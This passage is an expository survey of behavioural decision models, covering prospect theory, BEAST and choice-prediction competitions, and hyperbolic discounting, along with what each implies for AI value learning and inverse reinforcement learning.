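One pair of problems in their experiment shows why the reference point matters. Participants considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. When the possible loss grew by $30, the median participant wanted the possible win to grow by $62 to make up for it. The experimenters then added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything. When the smaller payoff was cut by $30, the median participant wanted only $29 more in the larger one. A shift of $70 is tiny compared with a person's total wealth, so expected utility doesn't explain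 why the compensation fell by about half.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which come from a weighting function:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones:

| Stated probability | Weight if it is a gain | Weight if it is a loss |
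|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Tversky and Kahneman found evidence for such weights when they asked 156 money managers to choose between two options. One paid $25,000 for certain. The other paid $25,000 if the Dow Jones index changed by less than 30 points the next day, nothing if it changed by 30 to 35 points, and $75,000 if it changed by more. Of the managers, 68% chose the sure amount. A second problem changed both options to pay nothing for a change below 30 points, and 77% preferred the one with the $75,000 prize. Making both choices violates expected utility theory, because the second problem removes the same payment from both options, yet 53% of the managers did so. A drop from certainty mattered more to them than an equal drop between intermediate probabilities.

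"Cumulative" refers to how the theory handles gambles with several outcomes. The weight of a gain is w of the chance of winning at least that much, minus w of the chance of winning more. For example, suppose a die roll pays $2, $4 or $6 for rolling that number and nothing for an odd number. The weight of the $6 is w(1/6), or 0.24. The weight of the $4 is w(1/3) − w(1/6), or 0.10, and that of the $2 is w(1/2) − w(1/3), or 0.08. Each prize has a probability of 0.17, so the theory overweights the $6 and underweights the other two. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the largest loss. The value of the gamble, V, is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

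For the refused bet this gives

V = 0.42 × 110^0.88 − 0.45 × 2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −32

Keeping what she has is worth 0, so the office worker refuses. She would accept if the prize rose to about $274. To risk $1,000 she would need about $2,740, since multiplying every amount by ten leaves the comparison unchanged. She can therefore refuse the small bet at any level of wealth and still take good large ones. The median participant in the 1992 experiment wanted only $202 to risk $100, so the published median parameters, taken together, describe someone more cautious than the median participant.

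### How well the patterns hold up

The 1992 estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who earned a flat $25 whatever they chose. Over three sessions, the students chose between gambles and series of sure amounts, which showed how much they valued each gamble. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. For losses, attitudes to risk were reversed. The median student would pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to escape a 95% chance. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. Individual answers were noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged 0.55. The students also showed no general trait of liking or disliking risk.

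Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) later confirmed the basic patterns on a much larger scale. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, they put the original 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker than in 1979. The study kept the original method, so the money was hypothetical.

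The size of loss aversion is less certain. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Alexander Brown and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96. The 95% interval for the mean was 1.82 to 2.10, but individual studies varied much more widely, and some found no loss aversion. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart limited their meta-analysis to studies that fitted cumulative prospect theory to gambles with both gains and losses, and estimated λ at only 1.31. Both estimates are below 2.25, so an observer who assumes that value for everyone is probably overestimating loss aversion in many people.

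People also differ widely in loss aversion. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues measured it with real money in representative surveys of the US population, covering about 3,000 people in total. Around half were loss tolerant, and many of these accepted bets that lose money on average. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may be why experiments on students find so much of it. But Kellen Mrkva and colleagues (2020), with 17,720 people in five samples, found more loss aversion among older and less educated people, and less among those who knew the subject of the decision well. Because these results conflict, a person's schooling is a poor guide to their λ.

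Even one person's λ depends on the questions asked. In 2015 Walasek and Stewart varied the range of the bets they offered. When gains ranged up to twice as high as losses, as in many experiments, participants looked loss averse. When the ranges were equal, the loss aversion disappeared, and when losses ranged higher than gains, it reversed. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, found something similar across nearly 10,000 choice problems. Their best interpretable model switches between two value functions, only one of which is clearly loss averse, and the sizes and variability of the payoffs best predict which one it uses. It also switches between two probability weighting functions.

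Prospect theory also does not specify where the reference point lies. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested whether models fitted to each person could explain how closely that person's choices followed a few simple rules. Among 139 people in one dataset, the test rejected standard prospect theory for 14%, but rejected a version with individual reference points for only 1.4%. This is modest support for individual reference points, because more flexible models are harder to reject. Aurélien Baillon, Han Bleichrodt and Vitalie Spinu, who collected those data, found that the most common reference points were the status quo and the highest payoff a person could be sure of getting.

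### A dislike of risk, or difficulty in valuing gambles

All of this evidence concerns the pattern of choices, and the economist Ryan Oprea has challenged the usual explanation for it. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. Participants received the contents of one box picked at random in the lottery version, and the average of all the boxes, with no risk, in the "mirror" version. If 10 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror is $2.50 described in a roundabout way.

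In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued both versions. They overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, just as they did with lotteries. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. In one of the loss-aversion tasks, half the boxes held −$10 and half held a prize. A mirror with a $14 prize pays a certain $2, but participants on average required a prize considerably above $10 to choose the mirror over nothing. People whose valuations were furthest from the average payoff in mirrors also tended to be furthest from it in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62 for deviations in the direction of prospect theory. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a mistake people make because gambles are hard to value.

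Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) soon challenged the result in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, finding that 75% of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. The other 25% largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the research blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* reports a rate of 55% in its own test of how people value mirrors.

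In this design, confused answers produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, so they matter more than mere noise would. Someone who answers at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will name about $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a gamble worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach the task, and that errors fell sharply as participants received corrections. He also objects to the critics' use of medians. Among participants who made no errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still differed significantly from the correct amount in every task, and about three-quarters of the deviations were in the direction of prospect theory. But careless answers to a few tasks would produce the same lopsided deviations, since a gamble worth $2.50 leaves more room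 for error above than below. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea accepts that fairly random choices can produce the pattern, but argues that such choices are among the shortcuts that mirrors are meant to detect.

Both sides therefore agree that careless valuation can look like prospect theory, but disagree about how common it was in older experiments. Simple choices between a gamble and a sure amount offer a cleaner test, because random answers push the results towards 50:50 rather than the fourfold pattern. George Wu, one of the critics, found large differences between lotteries and mirrors in such choices, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which the results for the two were nearly identical. Oprea's own results also weakened when he paid university students five times as much. The fourfold pattern was then 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion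 was 54% as strong. Some of the pattern probably arises without risk, but the evidence that most of it does comes from an unusually confusing task.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's finding that the pattern can arise without risk but denies that it counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky took their principles from perception, which involves no risk, and wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this view, difficulty in valuing gambles helps explain loss aversion and probability weighting but does not replace them.

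The cause of the pattern matters when inferring someone's values. Suppose the office worker pays $8 to insure her phone against a 5% chance of a $100 repair, as the median student in 1992 would have done. The expected payout is $5. If she paid the extra $3 because she dislikes bearing the risk, an assistant should renew the policy. If she paid it because she found the risk hard to price, the assistant should show her the calculation and let her choose again. We can't tell from her choice whether a dislike of losses is itself one of her values.

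The cause of the distortion also determines where the model applies. If the cause is difficulty, then λ and γ depend partly on the presentation of the options and will change when the display gets simpler. The distortion could also appear in decisions without risk, such as comparing phone contracts with several fees, where an observer would not think to correct for it. Wakker describes a use of prospect theory that fits this reading. In 2001, he and two colleagues proposed using the theory to estimate the distortions, subtracting them from a person's choices, and treating the remainder as a better guide to what she wants.

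### Prospect theory in robots and value learning

Prospect theory assigns each option a value, V, which a human model must convert into a probability of choosing that option. The usual method replaces the reward in the Boltzmann model with V. With β = 0.05, the office worker would accept the bet on $110 about 16% of the time. Engineers have used such models in robots, and one training objective for language models is based on the theory's value function.

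Minae Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, gave robots a human model of this kind. Their example is a choice between $100 and an 80% chance of $130. With the 1992 estimates, the gamble is worth only about as much as a sure $74, so the model predicts the cautious choice, which the ordinary Boltzmann model cannot. In one study, participants decided whether to brake or accelerate at a traffic light that might turn red. In another, participants stacked cups with a robot arm and could build either an efficient tower that might fall or a slower, stable one. The model based on prospect theory predicted their choices better than the Boltzmann model, and a robot that used it to anticipate its partner worked more safely and efficiently. But the experimenters set the rewards, so these studies did not test whether the model would recover unknown rewards.

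Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning attempts that recovery. Anirudha Majumdar, Sumeet Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, infer a person's costs and attitude to risk together. Their human model assumes that she evaluates an action by its expected cost under the most pessimistic probabilities in some set Q:

ρ(cost) = max over q in Q of Σ qᵢ × costᵢ

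She is neutral towards risk if Q contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst case if Q contains every possible distribution. Each observed decision rules out some possible sets Q, and linear programming finds those that remain.

For example, a driver might keep a long gap behind another car and lose 20 units of time by doing so. The car ahead has a 10% chance of braking hard, which would cause a collision without the gap. An observer who assumes that she is neutral towards risk must infer that a collision is at least as bad for her as losing 200 units of time. If it is really only as bad as losing 100, she is acting as though the chance of hard braking were at least 20%, which the richer model can represent. The observer cannot tell these explanations apart from one such decision, so the method needs situations in which the probabilities and the losses vary.

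Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, each following a lead car that manoeuvred at random. The method reproduced driving styles from nearly risk-neutral to very cautious, and matched the participants' driving better than a model that assumed risk neutrality. The sample was small, and because the drivers' true costs could not be observed, the test again measured how well the method matched behaviour, not whether it recovered those costs.

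This human model is also narrower than prospect theory. It has no reference point, and as long as Q includes the true probabilities, it can only make a person more cautious. It therefore cannot reproduce the behavior of the 25 students in the 1992 study, who all gambled to avoid a likely loss. Lillian Ratliff and Eric Mazumdar later developed a method that can use value functions from prospect theory, and tested it on a simulated agent moving around a grid.

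## Which models best predict choices between gambles

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on problems they picked because people's answers were surprising. A value learner will mostly meet ordinary problems, so a more useful test is how well a theory predicts choices between gambles that were not chosen for surprising results. Two open competitions, CPC15 in 2015 and CPC18 in 2018, ran this test. Most of the best entries in 2018 built on BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), a theory that Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016) set out in *From Anomalies to Forecasts*.

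### An average plus a few imagined outcomes

BEAST assumes that a person gives each option a value with three parts and takes the option with the higher total:

value = expected payoff + average of a small mental sample + noise

The expected payoff is the plain average, with no curve applied to the money and no weights applied to the probabilities. The noise shrinks when the choice is trivial, for instance when one gamble is clearly better than the other. For the middle part, the person imagines a few outcomes of each option, drawing each one with one of four "sampling tools". Applied to the earlier choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130, the tools work like this:

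| Tool | How it draws an outcome | Chance that the gamble looks at least as good as the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | With the real probabilities | 80% |
| Equal weighting | As if all possible payoffs were equally likely | 50% |
| Sign | With the real probabilities, but all gains count as the same amount, say $130 | 80% |
| Pessimism | Takes the worst payoff | 0% |

If the office worker is equally likely to use each tool and there is no noise, she takes the gamble 52.5% of the time when she makes one draw. Any tie goes to the gamble because its expected payoff is $4 higher. If she makes three draws, one bad draw outweighs two good ones, because winning adds only $30 and missing out costs $100. She therefore takes the gamble only when all three draws are good, which happens 14% of the time. Prospect theory explains the same preference for the sure $100 with its value function and decision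 weights.

The two theories differ most over rare events. With the 1992 estimates, prospect theory always gives a 5% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.13. In BEAST, equal weighting exaggerates a chance that small, but a sample of three unbiased draws misses the event 86% of the time. People can therefore overweight a rare event in one situation and neglect it in another, and experiments have found both tendencies.

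BEAST also drops the older theories' assumption that people understand and believe the description of a gamble. Its developers had studied how people respond to feedback. Seeing the results of earlier choices strongly affects later ones, even when the gamble is fully described.

### The 2018 competition

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes CPC18, a competition that covered 270 choices between two gambles. Each of 926 participants faced 30 of these problems and made each choice 25 times, first five times without feedback and then 20 with it. The problems came from a space wide enough to include 14 classic anomalies. The organisers published the data for 210 problems, 150 of them from CPC15, and kept the other 60 secret until the deadline. Entrants had to predict what share of people would choose each option.

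Twenty of the 46 registered teams submitted a model. The winner used gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the payoffs and probabilities, some hand-made psychological features (such as how often one gamble pays more than the other), and BEAST's prediction. A modified BEAST with no machine learning came second, and the difference could be due to chance. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th.

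The organisers reported accuracy as an "equivalent number of observations", which compares a model with simply watching other people. Suppose people's choices in a problem have a variance of S² around a true average μ. Someone who predicts the next person's choice from the average of n others has an expected squared error of S² + S²/n. A model that predicts m has an expected squared error of S² + (m − μ)². The two are equally good when

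n = S² / (m − μ)²

with the top and bottom each averaged over all problems. For the winner, n was 23.7, so one would have to watch 24 people face a problem before their average predicted the next person better than the model did. The runner-up scored 22.7 and the entry without theory 15.2.

Prospect theory is meant for choices with stated probabilities and no feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues also compared the theories on those choices alone. They fitted every theory except BEAST to 182 such problems, then predicted the choices in 48 new ones. BEAST's settings came from data that included feedback and unknown probabilities, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

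| Model | Mean squared error | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 15.2 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 0.0198 | 7.2 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 3.2 |
| Prospect theory without random error | 0.1406 | 0.97 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.57 |

In decision by sampling, people make simple comparisons between an option's amounts and probabilities and those in memory or in the other option, and count how often the option wins. In the priority heuristic, they check the worst payoffs first, then their probabilities, then the best payoffs, and stop at the first clear difference.

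BEAST's prediction error was half that of the best version of prospect theory. But adding random noise to prospect theory cut its prediction error by a factor of seven, because a theory without noise predicts that everyone will make the same choice. For an observer, including noise in the human model may therefore matter more than having the right theory of risk. The fitted version of prospect theory also had much weaker loss aversion than the 1992 version, with a coefficient of 1.14 instead of 2.25.

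### Theories as constraints on a neural network

A competition can rank theories, but it can't show which of their shared assumptions is wrong. To test these assumptions, Peterson and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems, more than thirty times as many as in any earlier dataset, and rebuilt the main theories as neural networks with different constraints. If relaxing an assumption improves predictions on new problems, the assumption was wrong. Their expected-utility network could learn any curve for the value of money, but had to multiply each value by its stated probability and add up the results. The prospect-theory network could also learn any weighting of the probabilities. A broader class could value a gamble by any rule that used only that gamble's payoffs and probabilities. The broadest, "context-dependent" class took both gambles as input and had no constraints.

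The networks trained on about 9,000 problems and predicted the rest. Accuracy here is the share of new problems for which a model picked the option that most people chose:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained, context-dependent | 84.81% |

The models' accuracies span only 3.4 percentage points, so expected utility already predicts the majority choice in most problems. But accuracy gives equal weight to a 51:49 split and a 95:5 split. Squared error fell less from expected utility to prospect theory than from prospect theory to a model that could use any rule for valuing each gamble separately. It fell most when the model could consider both gambles together. None of the 21 other published theories tested did better than prospect theory. BEAST, which also compares the gambles with each other,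 predicted best when data were scarce but did worse than the unconstrained network as data increased.

The mixture of theories, the interpretable model with two value functions and two probability weighting functions, is an attempt to explain what the unconstrained network had learned. Like prospect theory, it computes a weighted sum, but it blends its functions in proportions that depend on both gambles. One weighting function is a straight line and the other overweights small probabilities. When every payoff of one gamble is better than every payoff of the other, the model skips the sum and predicts that people will choose the worse gamble at a fixed rate. It came within 0.7 points of the unconstrained network and needed less data to perform well.

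### Whether an option has a fixed value

The Boltzmann model and prospect theory both assign each option a value that does not depend on what else is on offer. The success of the context-dependent models casts doubt on this. Three gambles on one roll of a die show how such values can fail to exist:

| Roll | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| 3 or 4 | $2 | $3 | $1 |
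| 5 or 6 | $3 | $1 | $2 |

Each gamble pays $2 on average, but B pays more than A on four of the six rolls, C pays more than B on four, and A pays more than C on four. BEAST's unbiased tool favours whichever option is ahead more often. Someone who chose that way would prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, and these preferences can't be represented by giving each gamble a single value. An observer who saw only the first two choices would confidently but wrongly predict a choice of C over A.

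Peterson and colleagues did not show that people have such circular preferences, and part of their result can be explained without them. Their more constrained networks assume that choices are equally noisy for every pair of gambles. If each gamble has a fixed value but some pairs are harder to compare, then β varies between pairs, which only the unconstrained network can represent. However, extra noise moves choices towards 50:50 without changing which option most people prefer, so it does not directly explain why the unconstrained network also predicted the majority choice correctly more often.

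The result has two possible interpretations for value learning. The office worker may have no settled value for a phone contract until she sees the alternatives, so there would be no fixed value to infer. Or she may have stable wants that the comparison distorts, and a better human model could correct for the distortion. Both interpretations predict the same choices. Under either one, an assistant that learned her tastes from how she compared contracts A and B could be wrong about how she would compare A with C.

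### Online choices and laboratory choices

Some of what the networks learned is specific to the people who supplied the data. The 2021 study used online workers, whose choices were closer to 50:50 than those of the mostly student participants in the laboratory competitions. The difference is clearest when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower than the other's and is higher for at least one amount. In CPC15, between 84% and 100% of people chose the dominating gamble in nearly all such problems. In the 2021 study, the share ranged from 62% to 97%.

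A network trained on the laboratory data therefore predicts the online choices poorly, with a squared error of 0.027. The error falls to 0.015 on the assumption that 28% of the online participants guess and the rest choose as people do in the laboratory, but with their log-odds reduced to 62%. A gamble that 95% of people choose in the laboratory would then get only 76% of the choices online. This correction closes more than half of the gap between networks trained on laboratory data and those trained on online data.

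The fixed rate of mistakes in the mixture of theories may therefore partly reflect inattention among online workers. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants on 1,000 further problems, but those participants were also online. Guessing looks like indifference, so an observer who took the online choices at face value would conclude that people barely care about differences that matter a good deal to them when they are paying attention.

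### How well the winning model transfers

In the final version of the competition paper, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, on more data. They measure "completeness", the share of predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − unavoidable error)

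Some error is unavoidable because the people in a sample never choose exactly as the whole population would. A score of 0% means that the model predicts no better than guessing, and 100% means that only sampling error remains.

BEAST-GB scored above 92% on CPC18, on the 2021 data and on HAB22, which combines 15 experiments on one-off choices between simple gambles. BEAST on its own, with its old settings, scored 88.9% on CPC18 and 65.8% on the 2021 data, but only 36% on HAB22. The best version of prospect theory scored 93.8% on HAB22. Prospect theory had an advantage, because He, Analytis and Bhatia, who assembled HAB22, had fitted it to each participant separately. Still, the ranking of theories depends on the problems and the people. Many participants in HAB22 responded only weakly to expected payoffs, whereas BEAST assumes these strongly influence choices.

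BEAST-GB scored 94.8% on the same data, even though BEAST's poor predictions were among its inputs. Those predictions were still useful for the decision trees to correct because they put the problems in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.82 with the real choices. On the 2021 data, removing the hand-made features made predictions worse even after training on all of the nearly 9,000 available problems, so that was still too little data for the algorithm to learn the same ideas without them.

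Plonsky and colleagues also trained BEAST-GB on 14 of the 15 experiments in HAB22 and predicted the remaining one, with an average completeness of 85.3%. For problems that appeared in several experiments, BEAST-GB predicted choices in the new experiment with 10% less error than assuming that people would choose as they had on the same problem in other experiments. None of the 53 behavioural models in the comparison beat that assumption.

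All these scores are for the average choice of a group, while an assistant usually has one user. In a second CPC18 contest, entrants predicted how 30 particular people would choose in five problems each. The training data contained each person's choices in 25 other problems and other people's choices in the five. None of the 12 entries did better than predicting that each person would behave like the average participant. Peterson and colleagues had slightly more success by adjusting the mixture of theories to each individual, with an error of 0.058, compared with 0.063 for prospect theory. People surely differ in how they weigh risks, but data about the individual has so far improved predictions only a little.

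### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between gambles that a language model had described without naming any payoff or probability. One description included praise for an option's consistency and a warning that it offered no "surprisingly high rewards". That option paid $1 for certain, while the alternative paid $5 with a probability of 23% and $2 otherwise. Choosing the $1 is reasonable for someone who has read only the descriptions, but it would be a mistake for someone who could see the numbers, because the alternative always paid more.

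About 31 people made each choice, and the models had to predict the results for 100 unseen problems. After further training on the other 900 problems, the language model GPT-4o had an error of 0.0121 and predicted the majority choice 87% of the time. Adding real choices between numerical gambles to its training reduced the error to 0.0110, while adding choices simulated with BEAST did not help. When a language model instead extracted BEAST's features from the descriptions, such as which option had the better worst outcome, the error was 0.0395. On numerical gambles, however, BEAST-GB did better than a trained GPT-4o.

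BEAST's features may have done badly because the language model misjudged how people would interpret the text, or because people choose differently when there are no numbers to compare. Either way, an observer has one more unknown to account for. If the office worker rejects a phone plan described as "rarely" having hidden fees, she may hate fees, or she may take "rarely" to mean one month in five.

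### How few rules are enough

If people's choices follow a few simple rules, an observer could model people with those rules without fitting a large network. Seror tested this idea with eight rules that have no adjustable parameters. For each choice, he listed the rules that recommended the option the person took. He then assigned each choice to one of its listed rules, using as few rules as possible for each person. An index computed from these assignments is close to 1 if a single rule explains nearly all of a person's choices.

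The index averaged 0.545 for 686 participants in CPC18. Two of the rules, "take the left option" and "take the right option", produce a minimum of about 0.52, because one of them fits any choice. The part that reflects the other rules averaged 0.028 in CPC18 and 0.006 in CPC15.

A few rules account for most of that small excess. The salience rule, which picks the option that wins the comparison with the largest contrast between payoffs, accounts for about 40% of it. Adding a rule that compares the most likely payoffs raises the figure to 71%, and adding one that avoids the largest possible regret raises it to 82%. For 52.9% of participants, the concentration was higher than BEAST could account for, so BEAST probably misses some structure in how they choose. But this test treats the set of problems as fixed. When Seror also resampled the problems in a similar test of prospect theory, the share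 of participants with more concentration than the theory predicted fell from 62% to 23%. The rules are a useful clue to what BEAST leaves out, but they are too weak to model human choice by themselves.

### Prediction and inference

Simple theories capture most of what is predictable about group choices in the settings that suit them. Prospect theory captured 93.8% of it for one-off choices between simple gambles, and BEAST captured 88.9% for the more varied problems in CPC18. Machine learning adds a few percentage points in those settings, and much more when a theory is applied to unfamiliar problems or people. If the aim is only to forecast group choices between numerical gambles, a hybrid such as BEAST-GB is the best-supported option.

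Inferring values is a different task from predicting choices. It requires a model in which the learner can vary what people want and see how their choices change. Neither BEAST-GB nor the pre-trained network of Bourgin and colleagues contains a separate quantity for what people want.

Extracting such a model from an accurate predictor may be hard even in principle. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, illustrate this with a buyer who considers a few yes-or-no features of a car, such as whether it is electric, white or cheap. In the simple model, each feature either counts or doesn't, and the buyer accepts a car with enough of those that count. Finding which features count is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features. If each feature can instead have any numerical weight,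 standard methods quickly find weights that predict the buyer's decisions, but those weights may not reveal which features the buyer cares about. This is a worst-case result, and with three features anyone could check every combination.

BEAST is easier to adapt, because an observer can replace its dollar payoffs with unknown rewards and treat the sampling tools as the source of mistakes. No simple formula gives BEAST's choice probabilities, so the observer would have to run many simulations for each possible reward function. A network trained to imitate BEAST could speed this up. The observer would also be assuming which behavior reflects wants and which reflects mistakes. If the office worker often thinks of the worst case, BEAST's explanation would be the way she samples, but she might say that she cares about avoiding disasters.

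The mixture of theories predicts choices better than prospect theory and its values are still easy to interpret, but it contains two value functions. In some problems people choose as if a $100 loss matters more than a $100 gain, and in others as if the two matter equally. An assistant that manages the office worker's savings needs to know which of these reflects what she wants. The model can't identify this because it was fitted only to predict her choices.

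## Choices over time: discounting and present bias

People also contradict themselves over time. On Sunday evening the office worker may prefer to eat food from home all week, but at noon on Monday prefer the café. Prospect theory and BEAST cannot represent this change of mind because they do not account for when a reward arrives. Economists represent timing with a discount function, which gives the weight of a reward D days away.

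### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting, the kind in the Bellman equation, multiplies a reward by γ for each day of waiting, so an amount A in D days is worth Aγ^D now. Hyperbolic discounting divides it instead:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means more impatience. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, an immediate reward keeps its full weight and any later one has the weight bδ^D. The factor δ works like γ, while b, the present-bias parameter, is a one-off penalty for not being immediate. Someone without present bias has a b of 1. (Economists write b as β, which here already stands for the rationality parameter.)

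The table shows what four payments are worth today to three imaginary people. The first has γ = 0.9, the second has k = 0.2, and the third has b = 0.9 and δ = 0.99, with time measured in days. These people are far more impatient than most, which makes the differences easier to see.

| | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 100 | 99.0 | 4.24 | 4.20 |
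| Hyperbolic | 100 | 91.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 100 | 98.0 | 66.6 | 72.5 |

All three discounters take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. When both payments are a month further off, the exponential discounter still prefers the $100. The other two prefer the $110 but switch to the $100 as the dates approach. The hyperbolic discounter switches when the $100 is five days away, when both payments are worth $50 to it. The quasi-hyperbolic discounter switches only when the $100 becomes immediate, because until then b lowers both values by the same proportion.

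Exponential discounting rules out such preference reversals because each day of waiting changes the value of every option by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other discount function guarantees this.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

The behavior of a person whose preferences reverse over time depends on whether she foresees the reversal. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 per step, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so she prefers it to staying away. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she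 would rather go home.

A resolute person sticks to her original plan anyway. A naive person makes a new plan at every step and wrongly assumes that she will follow it. A sophisticated person predicts what she will do later and picks the best first step in light of that. All three have the same reward function, but an observer who assumes that people are consistent would reach three different conclusions:

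| | What she does | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | Exercise is worth the effort to her |
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | She likes having a membership but not exercising |
| Sophisticated | Never joins | The gym is not worth it to her |

Even if we know that she is naive and that k = 1, her behaviour does not fully determine her reward function. Suppose she enjoys having a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercising (−1) and gets no later benefit from it. Joining is again worth 1 at the outset, and exercising is again worth −1 once she has joined. The two reward functions therefore produce identical behaviour, including the same rate of random errors in the Boltzmann model. Yet a person with the first would probably be grateful for a push to exercise, and a person with the second would not.

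Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity affects nearly every setting that ends after a limited number of steps. For any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter but implies a different best policy for someone who discounts exponentially at almost any discount rate. The proof concerns behaviour in one setting, so observing a second setting can help resolve the ambiguity. If the gym let people book a class a month ahead, only the person who benefits from exercise would book it.

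Attempts at self-control are another clue. A naive office worker packs a lunch but goes to the café anyway, while a sophisticated one might leave her bank card at home so that she can't buy lunch there. Economists call this kind of restriction a commitment device. It is hard to explain without some inner conflict, since a consistent person gains nothing by removing an option she would not take.

### A value learner that allows for inconsistency

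Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built naive and sophisticated planners into a value learner. Their setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives a walker one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be tempting at the door and disappointing overall. The value of taking action a in state s, seen from a delay of d steps, is

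EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The walker chooses by the Boltzmann model, with d = 0 for whatever she does now. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive walker works it out with a delay of d + 1, as if she will still see the doughnut from a distance when she is standing next to it. The sophisticated walker uses a delay of 0, which is how she will really choose when she gets there.

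One walker, Alice, sets off along the shortest route to the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. A consistent person who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the other doughnut shop, which was closer to her starting point, and one who preferred the café would have kept walking. Alice's route fits a naive person who prefers the café. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar tastes, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

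The value learner works backwards from the walker's route. The unknowns are the reward of each restaurant, the walker's beliefs about which restaurants are open, the type of planner, the rationality parameter and k. The learner starts with uniform priors, tries every combination on a grid of values, and applies Bayes' rule. It infers from Alice's route that she is either naive or extremely error-prone. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than a doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

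If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, she could have taken the detour to get noodles and then settled for the café. The learner keeps this explanation alongside the others and gives it more weight if she probably believed the shop was open.

In a third example, a walker ends up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after taking Beth's long route. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A learner that assumes consistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the long walk as a random error.

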